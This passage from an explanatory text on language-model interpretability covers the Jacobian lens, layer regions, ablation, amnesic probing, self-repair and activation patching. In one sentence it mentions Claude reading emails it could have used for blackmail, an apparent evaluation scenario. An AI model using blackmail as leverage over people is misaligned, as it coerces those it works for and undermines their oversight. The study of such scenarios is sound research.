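Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different replacement for the missing layers, based on the effect of a small change. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the activation at position t. The remaining layers pass the change on, and the last layer's activation at t, or at some later position t', changes by approximately J·δ. The matrix J, called a Jacobian, contains the rate at which each number in the last layer changes with each number in layer k. The Jacobian lens uses the average of these matrices over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

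```
J_k = average of ∂h_last,t' / ∂h_k,t   (all t, all t' ≥ t, all prompts)

Jacobian lens:  softmax(U · norm(J_k · h_k))
```

If J_k were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, this would be the logit lens.

The averaging strongly affects what the lens picks up. Suppose one direction raises the score of "France" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, while another direction raises it by 0.5 in every context. The averages are 0 and 0.5, so only the weaker but consistent direction shows up in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to know which words a state disposes the model to say in general, rather than what it contributes to one sentence.

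Ostrow and colleagues express the preference as a product. For a direction v of length 1,

```
‖J_k · v‖ = average size of v's effect
            × steadiness of the effect over later positions
            × steadiness of the effect over contexts
```

Both kinds of steadiness range from 0 to 1. In the example, the direction with the larger effect has a steadiness over contexts of 0. Steadiness over positions is higher for lasting content, such as a document's topic, than for content that changes from word to word, such as part of speech. In small transformers trained on artificial sequences, the lens's ranking of the hidden variables almost exactly matched the theory's predictions. Ostrow and colleagues have not tested these predictions on a full-sized language model. They found that the average Jacobian in four open language models differed from the Jacobians of individual prompts, so the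 average may not describe any actual sentence well.

The choice of lens affects where an answer seems to arise. On one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before it could answer "red".

| Lens | Top readout, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|
| Logit | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" up to about 58 percent of depth, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned | "red" from 38 percent of depth onward |
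| Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens suggests that the model reached its answer before it identified the planet. The other two suggest the opposite order, which is the order the question seems to require.

Intermediate results within a single prompt can also appear at different stages. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 rising together in the early middle layers, then separating at about 71 percent of depth. 21 reached the top of the readout first, 42 reached it about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 reached it only in the final layers.

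Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, where each prompt required a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered this word most often in every set, although its lead over the logit lens was small in two of them. On two-step questions, removing its direction for the word changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but this is a disadvantage only if the aim is prediction. The Mars example suggests that a lens can predict the answer well and still fail to show the steps that lead to it.

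### Three regions of layers

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to divide the network into three regions, which they call "sensory", "workspace" and "motor" after the parts of the brain that take in signals, share information and control movement. The workspace is the middle band mentioned in the first section, from about 38 to 92 percent of the network's depth. They call these boundaries layers 38 and 92 because they measured 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100. In a model with 50 layers, these would be layers 19 and 46. Because the measured layers are about four percentage points apart, the boundaries can't be more exact than that, and they look sharper than they are.

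The division starts from a comparison of the directions that the lens assigns to each token at every layer. Two layers count as alike if the same tokens have directions close to each other in both, for example if "France" is close to "Spain" and far from "bread" in both layers. Compared this way, the layers formed an early block covering roughly the first third of the network, a long middle block and a short late one. In some models the change between blocks was more gradual, and some blocks contained smaller ones.

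Four further measurements changed at roughly the same depths:

| Measurement | Sensory | Workspace | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top readouts include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Steep rise |
| How far a few tokens stand out from the rest (excess kurtosis) | Hardly at all | Clearly | Less again |
| How often the top token stays the same at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions | About as often as chance | Much more often | Back towards chance |
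| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the lens's directions occupy | Small | Large | Larger still |

In the middle region, the readout consists of a few specific words that persist as the text continues and are mostly not the next word. In the last few layers, it becomes a prediction of the next word.

All four measurements depend on the same lens, so they are not independent of one another. In early layers, the lens's directions occupy only a few dimensions, so the readout could distinguish few words there whatever the activation contained. The top token also persists partly because the method averages over later positions, which favours lasting content. But the lens has this bias at every layer, so the bias alone doesn't explain why persistent words appear in the middle layers and not the early ones.

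The boundary between "workspace" and "motor" is less well founded. Gurnee and colleagues chose it after looking at the measurements and say they have no principled definition of the difference. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two functions in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They built a version of the lens that left out each activation's effect on the output at its own position, hoping to lose the next-word predictions and keep the intermediate concepts. The modified lens was worse at finding both. It had the right intermediate word in its top ten at about 15 combinations of layer and position per prompt, compared with 18.7 for the normal lens.

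### Are the early layers empty or only unreadable?

The near absence of readable words in the first third of the network has two possible explanations. The early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may contain it in a form that the lens can't read. Yan and colleagues give a reason to take the second explanation seriously. Let f be the function that turns an activation h into the average of the last layer's activations at the same and later positions. If activations followed a normal distribution, the average Jacobian would be exactly the matrix that best predicts f(h) from h:

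```
average Jacobian = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹
```

In practice, errors arise because no single matrix can reproduce a curved function and because real activations aren't normally distributed. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest in the early layers, where the most processing still lies ahead. Ostrow and colleagues object that the equation is a poor guide to what the lens does because a transformer's activations are so far from normal, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This objection weakens the case for treating the lens as nearly optimal, but not the suspicion that it fails in early layers. Yan and colleagues describe their work as unfinished.

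To find out whether anything changes at 38 percent, researchers therefore need a measurement that does without the lens.

### The ambiguous-input experiment

To look for something like the ignition that global workspace theory predicts, Gurnee and colleagues ran the experiment with mixed countries described in the first section. They used sixteen pairs of countries, A and B, whose names are single tokens, and inserted the mixture (1 − α)·e_B + α·e_A into each of the forty sentences, where e_A and e_B are the two countries' embeddings. At each layer, they calculated how far along the line from pure B to pure A the activation lies:

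```
share(α) = (h(α) − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²
```

where h_A and h_B are the activations for the pure countries in the same sentence and at the same layer. The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A.

If α is 0.3, a layer that only passes the mixture on has a share of about 0.3, and the early layers behaved roughly like this. From about 38 percent of depth onward, the share would typically be close to 0 at α = 0.3 and stay there as α increased, until α reached a threshold and the share jumped close to 1.

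This is evidence for a stage of commitment because the input remains a mixture throughout. The middle layers discard the proportions and treat a country that is 30 percent A much like pure B, whereas a network that only re-described its input could keep the proportions to the end. The calculation uses only recorded activations, so the result does not depend on the Jacobian lens. The change also ends at about the depth where the lens's readouts become meaningful, which would be a strange coincidence if the lens were worthless. Janiak and colleagues had already found, with a different method, that middle-layer activations stay stable over a range of inputs and then change sharply at a boundary.

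The commitment develops over about a fifth of the network's depth. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much α has to increase for the share to rise from 10 to 90 percent. This width would be 0.8 for a layer that follows the mixture exactly. The measured width was large in the early layers and fell steeply between about 21 and 42 percent of depth.

Different parts of an activation also settle at different depths. The researchers separated the part along the lens's directions from the rest, and examined both at the value of α where the input was most ambiguous on average. In early layers, nearly all shares were close to 0.5. By about half of the network's depth, the shares for the part along the lens's directions were near 0 or 1 in most trials, while many shares for the rest were still near 0.5. By the middle of the workspace region, the shares for both parts had split this way. Unlike the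 basic result, this comparison depends on the lens.

The readout also suggests that the early layers are not always empty at the country's own position. When the country was unambiguous, its name began to appear in the Jacobian lens after only a few layers. For the most ambiguous mixtures, neither name appeared until about 38 percent of the way through the model.

The share measures an activation's position along only one line, but the activation could also move off that line in a direction that records uncertainty. When the share is near 0, the proportions no longer have much effect along the line, but the activation may still carry some trace of the mixture in other directions.

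The resemblance to ignition in the brain is looser still. A person's response to the same faint sound varies between occasions, but the model always gives the same result for the same input, so the two clusters come from different sentences and pairs of countries. If the curve is steep and its threshold varies a little between sentences, most shares at a fixed α will fall near 0 or 1. The clusters therefore add little to the evidence from the steepness. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the competition they observed mirrors ignition. The experiment follows one pass through the layers, so it lacks the self-sustaining activity that Dehaene and Naccache consider important.

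### How much of a layer the lens describes

The Jacobian lens describes only a small part of each activation. Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations as sums of the lens's directions,

```
h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_K v_K,   with no c below zero
```

and kept adding directions until the next one improved the fit by less than a random direction would. The number K was near zero in the first third of the network and about 25 in the workspace region for a typical position. These 25 or so directions never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

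Directions that explain little of an activation's variance can still have a large effect on the output. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is always 10 or −10, the second is always 1 or −1, and the output depends only on the second. The second number accounts for only 1/101 of the variance, about 1 percent. Ostrow and colleagues prove more generally that the directions the lens favours can explain almost any share of the variance.

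In Claude, the readable part had a disproportionate effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues took probe directions for unstated intermediate concepts, such as China, and split each into a part that the lens could read, which held 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, and a remainder. They then swapped one concept for another in 90 two-step questions. Swapping only the readable part changed the answer to match the new concept in 61 percent of cases, while swapping only the remainder did so in 28 percent. The lens therefore misses most of what a layer contains, but it misses less of what affects the answers to questions like these.

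The top 25 readouts can represent fewer than 25 separate thoughts. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared among the top 25 readouts at any given comma, counting words that appeared at any layer of the workspace region. At a single layer, only one or two appeared. With a list of 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The state evidently represented the category, which the lens could show only by listing its members. When eight animals were followed by colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

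### Concepts without a single word, and other models

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it can't directly show a concept whose name takes several tokens. While Claude read emails that it could have used for blackmail, the lens showed "black" and "ext" (presumably the start of "extortion"), and a reader had to guess the rest. For a question that involved photosynthesis, the closest readout was "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative, the template lens, by averaging the activations just before a given word in many short passages. It found long words about as reliably as short ones, but it sometimes showed the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. A concept's absence from the Jacobian lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it. Some readouts also make no sense to anyone.

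Most of these results come from Claude models, whose weights only Anthropic can inspect, so tests on open models are important. The calculation is easy to repeat. *JLence*, a reimplementation that runs on a laptop, covers four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its Jacobians match the directly measured effects of small changes to within 1 or 2 percent, which confirms the calculation but not the interpretation.

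Yan and colleagues come closer to testing the interpretation. With only 200 examples, their lens for Qwen3-8B recovered intermediate concepts in all six kinds of task used by Gurnee and colleagues. A small minority of position pairs accounted for most of the total effect that the lens averages. When they kept only the strongest 20 percent of pairs, the number of places where the right concept appeared rose from 18.7 to 22.1, so the standard average apparently includes considerable noise. They did not repeat the ambiguous-input experiment. Its main measurement needs only recorded activations, so repeating it would be a simple way to test whether other models also settle on one interpretation about a third of the way through.

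## Removing information, directions or layers

A probe or a lens can show that a layer contains a noun's grammatical number or the word "Mars". If the model's response depends on that information, removing it should change the response. Ablation tests check this by removing directions within an activation, single components or whole layers. Newsome and colleagues used the same reasoning when they destroyed small parts of MT in monkeys. But a removal may damage something else, miss part of its target or cause later layers to compensate, so its effect is usually hard to interpret.

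### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked which grammatical properties BERT uses when it predicts words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions that the probe reads, and let the rest of the network continue. For a direction w of length 1, the removal is a projection:

```
h_new = h − (w · h) w
```

Now w · h_new is 0 for every word, so this probe can no longer tell any two words apart.

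Suppose each activation h consists of two numbers. Nouns average (4, 2), verbs average (0, −1), and a probe that separates them uses the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). For the average noun, w · h is 4, and removing the component along w leaves (4 − 2.4, 2 − 3.2) = (1.6, −1.2). For the average verb, w · h is −0.8, and the same step leaves (0.48, −0.36). The averages still differ, so a new probe could separate nouns from verbs.

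Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on what was left, projected out its direction too, and repeated this until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). In the example, a second step would reduce every word to (0, 0) and erase everything else the activation contained. BERT's activations have 768 numbers, so they can lose more directions before nothing is left, but for one property INLP removed 738.

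Because such a large cut would harm almost any model, the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to output, and it was right 94 percent of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
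| Grammatical relation to the parent word | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The start of a phrase is the clearest case of information that a probe can find but BERT does not need. The probe was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the most common label, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using it in an earlier layer.

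They also report that probe accuracy and the effect of removal were almost unrelated across the six properties, with a rank correlation of about 0.09 (p = 0.87). This is weaker evidence, because with only six properties a rank correlation has to be close to 0.9 to be statistically significant. The properties also fall in the same order whether ranked by damage or by the number of directions removed, so the raw effects are a poor measure of their relative importance.

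In a version of the experiment that hid the word from BERT, removing information about part of speech (12 classes) lowered accuracy by 66 percentage points on determiners such as "the" and 74 on conjunctions, but only 9 on nouns and 12 on verbs. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". It seems to have lost the information that a grammatical word belonged there, as one would expect if the procedure had removed part of speech and not just added noise.

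### More precise removal

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared INLP with two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which runs from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. In the two-number example, the direction from the average verb to the average noun is (0.8, 0.6), and projecting it out moves both averages to (0.48, −0.64) in one step. The other method, LEACE, has been proven to remove everything a linear probe could use.

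The table shows word accuracy after removal of the property, with the result for an equal number of random directions in brackets.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 9% (5%) | 79% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 15% (5%) | 65% (94%) | 71% (94%) |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73% (90%) | 87% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so the test could no longer show that BERT uses those two. The newer methods removed between 12 and 45 directions instead of several hundred. They did much less damage, but removing random directions did almost none, so the damage was specific to the property.

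Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the damaged model the correct labels back as an extra input and retrained its last step. Accuracy then returned to about 97 percent for all three properties with the newer methods. For grammatical relations, it reached only 87 percent with INLP, which had evidently removed other useful information.

The original conclusion that BERT uses these properties therefore still holds, but most of the 87-point drop for grammatical relations in the first study probably came from unintended damage to other information. Under the newer methods, detailed part of speech replaces grammatical relations as the property that matters most.

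### Completeness and selectivity

Harding's ablation test must remove all of the target information and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, scored interventions on both requirements. They also used subject–verb agreement in BERT, with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The intervention should target the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and leave that of the noun nearer the verb ("keys") unchanged. They then checked the activation with separate probes, trained on different data from those that guide the intervention.

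For a property with k possible values, the scores for a removal are

```
completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) · d(after, uniform)
selectivity  = 1 − d(after, before) / m
reliability  = 2 · C · S / (C + S)
```

Completeness (C) uses the probe for the target property, and selectivity (S) uses the probe for the other property. The distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and m is the largest value d could take. Suppose the target probe still gives "singular" a probability of 90 percent after the removal. That is 0.4 from an even split, and the largest possible distance is 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. If the other probe's probability for "plural" falls from 80 to 60 percent, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which stays low unless both are high, so here it is about 0.32.

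Some of the methods that Canby and colleagues tested change a property to the opposite value instead of removing it. The results below are for BERT's last layer.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Reverses it, along linear directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
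| FGSM | Reverses it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, so the difference must come from how the methods use them. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is the aim of removing information. Changing "boy" to plural gives an activation close to that of a real sentence about boys, but removing number aims for a subject that is neither singular nor plural, which no English sentence has. The probes used for checking were not trained on such activations, so the low completeness of the removal methods may partly reflect probes working outside their training data.

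No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. This makes layers hard to compare, because a larger effect at layer 11 than at layer 4 may only mean that the method works better at layer 11. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a newer method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, along with higher reliability than AlterRep and FGSM in nearly all of its tests.

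### Removing a property from one layer at a time

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from BERT's earlier layers and compared the effect with that of removing random directions. When BERT could see the word, probes identified its part of speech, out of 12 classes, with more than 80 percent accuracy at every layer. Removing part of speech had the largest effect at layer 11 of 12, where it lowered BERT's accuracy by 41 percentage points. When the word was hidden, removal had the largest effect around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read the part of speech accurately only towards the end of the network.

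A ranking of layers by removal can therefore differ from a ranking by probe accuracy, and it can change with the task. The first result also conflicts with the order that Tenney and colleagues proposed, which places parts of speech in the early layers. But the exact positions are uncertain, because Elazar and colleagues used INLP without equalising the number of directions removed at different layers.

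Later layers often recovered what the researchers had removed. When the word was visible and they erased its part of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, so a later layer could have converted a remaining nonlinear trace back into a linear form. Attention could also have brought in related information from other words.

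### Later layers that compensate

A network can also repair its output when a component is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind as it completed factual statements, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from other prompts and compared two quantities:

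- The **direct effect** is the change in the answer's score if everything else in the network stays as it was.
- The **total effect** is the change once the later layers have responded to the replacement.

For most layers, the total effect of removing the layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal could also break whatever depends on that layer. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer than it normally does. Late feed-forward layers, which usually lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

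Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) in several families of models and on ordinary text. They measure it as

```
self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect
```

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

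Part of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from other components. Before the output, the network divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger than before. If the answer's score was 10 and everything becomes 2 percent larger, the score gains 0.2 from this alone. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 percent of self-repair. The size of this effect depends on whether the experimenter replaces the head's output with zeros, an average or the output from another text, so this choice can change how important a head appears.

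One of the monkeys with a damaged MT recovered after a week of daily practice. A network compensates within the same run, so the experimenter cannot measure the damage before this happens. A small effect from removing a component is therefore poor evidence that the component does nothing in normal operation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that networks are more likely to compensate for the loss of more important components.

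### A truth probe split into features

*Decodability is Not Causality*, the preprint from September 2026 mentioned in the first section, removed much smaller parts of an activation. It started from a direction that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The prompts asked the model to judge a factual statement but told it to answer incorrectly. At layer 20, a sparse autoencoder split the activation at the last token of the prompt into 16,384 features, each with a direction d and a strength f. The researchers ranked the features in two ways:

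```
probe ranking:   |w · d|
output ranking:  average size of ∂(score of "True" − score of "False") / ∂f
```

The first ranking orders features by how closely their direction matches the probe's direction w, and the second by how much a small change in the feature's strength would move the answer. The two rankings share 12 of their top 100 features. Chance would produce fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but 88 of the 100 features that match w most closely are not among the 100 to which the answer is most sensitive.

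The researchers then removed groups of features by subtracting f · d for each. Removing 54 of the features that ranked high on both lists flipped 27 percent of the answers, as mentioned earlier, while removing features from the probe's list alone flipped 6 percent. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips do not come from a general breakdown.

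The shared features had an advantage because the researchers chose them partly for their effect on the answer. This cannot fully explain the gap between the groups, since the 16 features with the highest output ranking flipped only 5 percent of answers on their own. But when the researchers ranked features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12 percent for shared features against 8.5 percent for probe-only ones.

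The study's title also overstates its results. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18 percent of answers, so the direction does affect the output. Removing another group of 16 features, chosen by how much they contribute to the probe's reading given how strongly they activate, flipped 17.6 percent, more than removing the shared group of the same size. The failure is specific to ranking features by direction alone, which ranks rarely or weakly active features highly.

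It is also unclear whether the removed features represent truth. In a test with 800 statements, removing them flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The model had answered "True" to 710 statements, so far more answers could flip in that direction, but 12 percent of "True" answers flipped, compared with 4 percent of "False" ones. Features that favour the word "True" would produce a similar pattern. Setting each feature to its average strength instead of zero would help distinguish the two possibilities, because it would preserve a constant push towards "True". The main results also come from one layer of one model.

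### Deleting and swapping layers

Removing a whole layer is the least precise of these interventions, but it requires no probe and no choice of property. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models such as GPT-2 and Pythia. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Deleting a middle layer did little harm, and swapping two neighbouring middle layers did even less, so neighbouring layers can apparently perform some of their computation in either order. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model.

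Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and deletion does great damage |
| Feature engineering | Builds up meaning from context | Probes for word meaning get better, but the logit lens shows no clear prediction |
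| Prediction ensembling | Turns meaning into candidates for the next token | From about mid-network, more neurons raise the scores of particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Suppresses unsuitable candidates | In the last layers, neurons that lower scores outnumber those that raise them |

For example, a probe that classified whether "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences did best in the middle layers, where the logit lens still showed an uncertain prediction.

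Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding that converts each token into the form the other layers take as input. Deleting it leaves every later layer with input unlike any it received in training, so the catastrophic effect does not mean that the model responds to what the first layer represents. The model's robustness to deleting middle layers is just as hard to interpret, since it could reflect redundancy or self-repair. The four stages remain a hypothesis, and most of the evidence for them comes from measurements other than deletion.

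### How long the input tokens matter

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested at what depth a model stops depending on each token's own vector. They replaced the vector at one position after a given layer with an uninformative average and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and hardly at all after that. By then, attention had presumably moved the information needed for the answer to the positions that produce it. The result was less clear on a question that required two steps of reasoning, but replacing vectors in the second half of the network again had little effect.

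How important a layer seems also depends on whether one measures its effect on the next token or on later ones. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, skipping a layer in the second half changed the prediction of the next token about as much as skipping one in the first half. But skipping a second-half layer only at earlier positions had almost no effect at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. Late layers thus mainly refine the prediction at their own position.

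If a model solved problems step by step through its layers, harder problems should need more depth. Csordás and colleagues found no such tendency across mathematics problems of varying difficulty or questions with varying numbers of steps. In Claude Opus 4.5, however, the Jacobian lens showed the intermediate results of a sum reaching the top of the readout in the order of the calculation. The models and measurements differ, and a result may become readable only after the model has started to use it. The evidence on depth is also limited, because most of these experiments used 10 to 20 problems per condition.

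### What necessity at a layer establishes

If a complete and selective removal changes the response, the response depended on something at that place in the network. As with Harding's tests, this can hold for many layers at once. In the sentence about the sister, erasing the vector at "France" at any layer before attention has copied the country elsewhere should spoil the later answer "Paris". The test therefore finds the depth at which the answer no longer depends on that position, but not a layer where the model recognises the country.

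If removing a component does not change the response, the model may still have been using the information it carried. Suppose two attention heads both copy the country to the position of the answer, and either copy is enough. Removing one head changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Only removing both reveals the dependence, and nobody can test every combination of components in a large network.

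Removal also provides little evidence about what a state represents. If the model stops answering "Paris" after a direction is removed, that direction might have carried the identity of the country, or only the fact that the text named a country. Setting the direction to its value for China and checking whether the model answers "Beijing" would distinguish the two.

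## Transplanting activations from one input to another

Removing an activation often leaves values in its place that no real input produces. Activation patching instead replaces the activation with one from another input. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), a researcher transplants an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the activation probably helps it recall where the landmark is.

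### Why replacing a whole layer can't single out a stage

The input that supplies the activation is the source, and the input that receives it is the base. A patch at position i after layer k makes the replacement

```
h_k,i(base)  ←  h_k,i(source)
```

and the remaining layers run as usual. To measure the effect, let z be the score of the source's answer minus the score of the base's answer:

```
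effect of a patch = z(patched run) − z(base run)
total effect      = z(source run)  − z(base run)
```

Suppose that z, here the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", is −4 for the Colosseum and 6 for the Eiffel Tower, so the total effect is 10. A patch that raises z from −4 to 1 has an effect of 5, half of the total.

Now suppose we replace the vectors at every position after layer k. If F_k stands for everything the network does after that layer, then

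```
output(patched run) = F_k(h_k(source)) = output(source run)
```

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the patch has the full effect for every k if the inputs have equal length and each layer reads only the output of the previous one. Even a layer that just copied its input would pass this test, so passing it doesn't show where the model recognises the landmark.

To distinguish stages, a patch must be partial, meaning that it replaces only some positions, components or directions. For patches at a single position, the design of a language model determines the results at both ends of the network. The table covers the case where each landmark's name is one token long.

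| Patched position | After the embedding | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| The landmark's name | Full effect | No effect |
| The last word, "in" | No effect | Full effect |

The results for the name match the earlier results for swapping "France" and "China". The word "in" has the same embedding in both sentences, and the model computes its answer from that position after the last layer. These four results hold whatever the model has learned. Finding the depths at which the landmark's position loses influence and the last position gains it requires an experiment.

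Partial patches can also hide an effect, because they mix the states of two inputs. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 of a small Qwen model moved the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the later layers still used the other word's state from the base review.

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) point out the same limit for instructions. They showed a model a picture with the question "Are there people?" and replaced the vector at the last token with the one from "How many people?". The vectors at the other positions still came from the first question, so even an exact copy of the second question's vector need not make the model behave as if it had been asked that question.

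### A model that counts objects

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, published in October 2025, compares patches and probes layer by layer in a 12-layer vision transformer. The model cuts each image into square tiles, which serve as tokens. An extra summary token gathers information from the tiles, and its final vector determines the answer. The researchers trained the model to count between 1 and 10 black shapes until it made no mistakes. Each shape was either a square that filled one tile or a rectangle that filled three.

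In the main example, one image contains a square A and a rectangle B, and the other contains only A. The model correctly answers 2 and 1. The researchers then transplanted vectors between the two images at each layer:

- Transplanting B's tiles, or the empty tiles from the same place in the other image, switched the answer only in early layers.
- Transplanting A's tile switched the answer only in the middle layers.
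- Transplanting the summary token switched the answer only in the final layers.

The result for A is surprising because A is in both images. If the vector for A's tile described only A, transplanting it should change nothing. Attention must have added some information about the rest of the image to that vector by the middle layers.

The researchers also trained linear probes to read the total count from single vectors, but the probe results did not match the effects of the patches.

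| Layers | Tile with an object: probe | Tile of A: does a patch switch the answer? | Summary token: probe | Summary token: does a patch switch the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Poor | No | Poor | No |
| Middle | Weak but improving | Yes | Above 90% | No |
| Final | Above 90% | No | Above 90% | Yes |

Someone who relied on probes would conclude that the object tiles matter most in the final layers, where replacing them has no effect. They would also place the summary token's influence too early.

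The mismatch for the middle-layer tiles is less striking than it looks in the table, because the two tests differ in difficulty. A patch only has to make 2 more likely than 1 to switch the answer, whereas the probe has to pick the right count out of ten. A vector that recorded only "more than one object" could pass the first test and fail the second. The probes also appear to have been trained on only 750 images, with vectors of 768 numbers, so they may have missed information that a better-trained probe would find.

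Tests with more objects support the idea that the middle-layer tiles hold only a rough count. In one test, the source contained a rectangle and three squares, and the base contained only the rectangle. With the layers numbered from 0 to 11, the results were:

| Transplanted tiles | Layers 6–7 | Layer 8 | Layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rectangle and one square | 3 | 2 | 1 |

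Adding a second square never raised the answer to 4. The transplanted tiles moved the answer towards the source's count but didn't reliably reproduce it. The researchers tested 20 pairs of images in all and report the same general pattern.

Object tiles have no effect in the final layers partly because of the model's design. After layer 11, the model reads only the summary token, so the tiles can't affect the answer, whatever they contain. But in the test with four objects, they also had no effect at layers 9 and 10, where attention could still have carried their contents to the summary token, so this part of the result is evidence about what the model learned.

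The study proposes that attention moves the count between positions. In the early layers, each tile records whether it contains part of an object. In the middle layers, attention reads from the object tiles and writes to the summary token. A probe can already find the count in the summary token by then, but if we transplant that token's activation, the base image's tiles keep sending it their own information and the model returns to its original answer. By the final layers this transfer has ended, so only changing the summary token affects the answer.

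The researchers call this account preliminary, and the patches alone can't confirm it. A more direct test would transplant the summary token at a middle layer and then block all attention from the tiles to it. If the account is right, the transplanted count should now survive. The study does not include this test, but researchers have blocked attention in a simpler task.

### Retrieving the right bracket

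In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as `([{}])`. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Each transformer had two layers with one attention head per layer, so this search could happen in only a few places.

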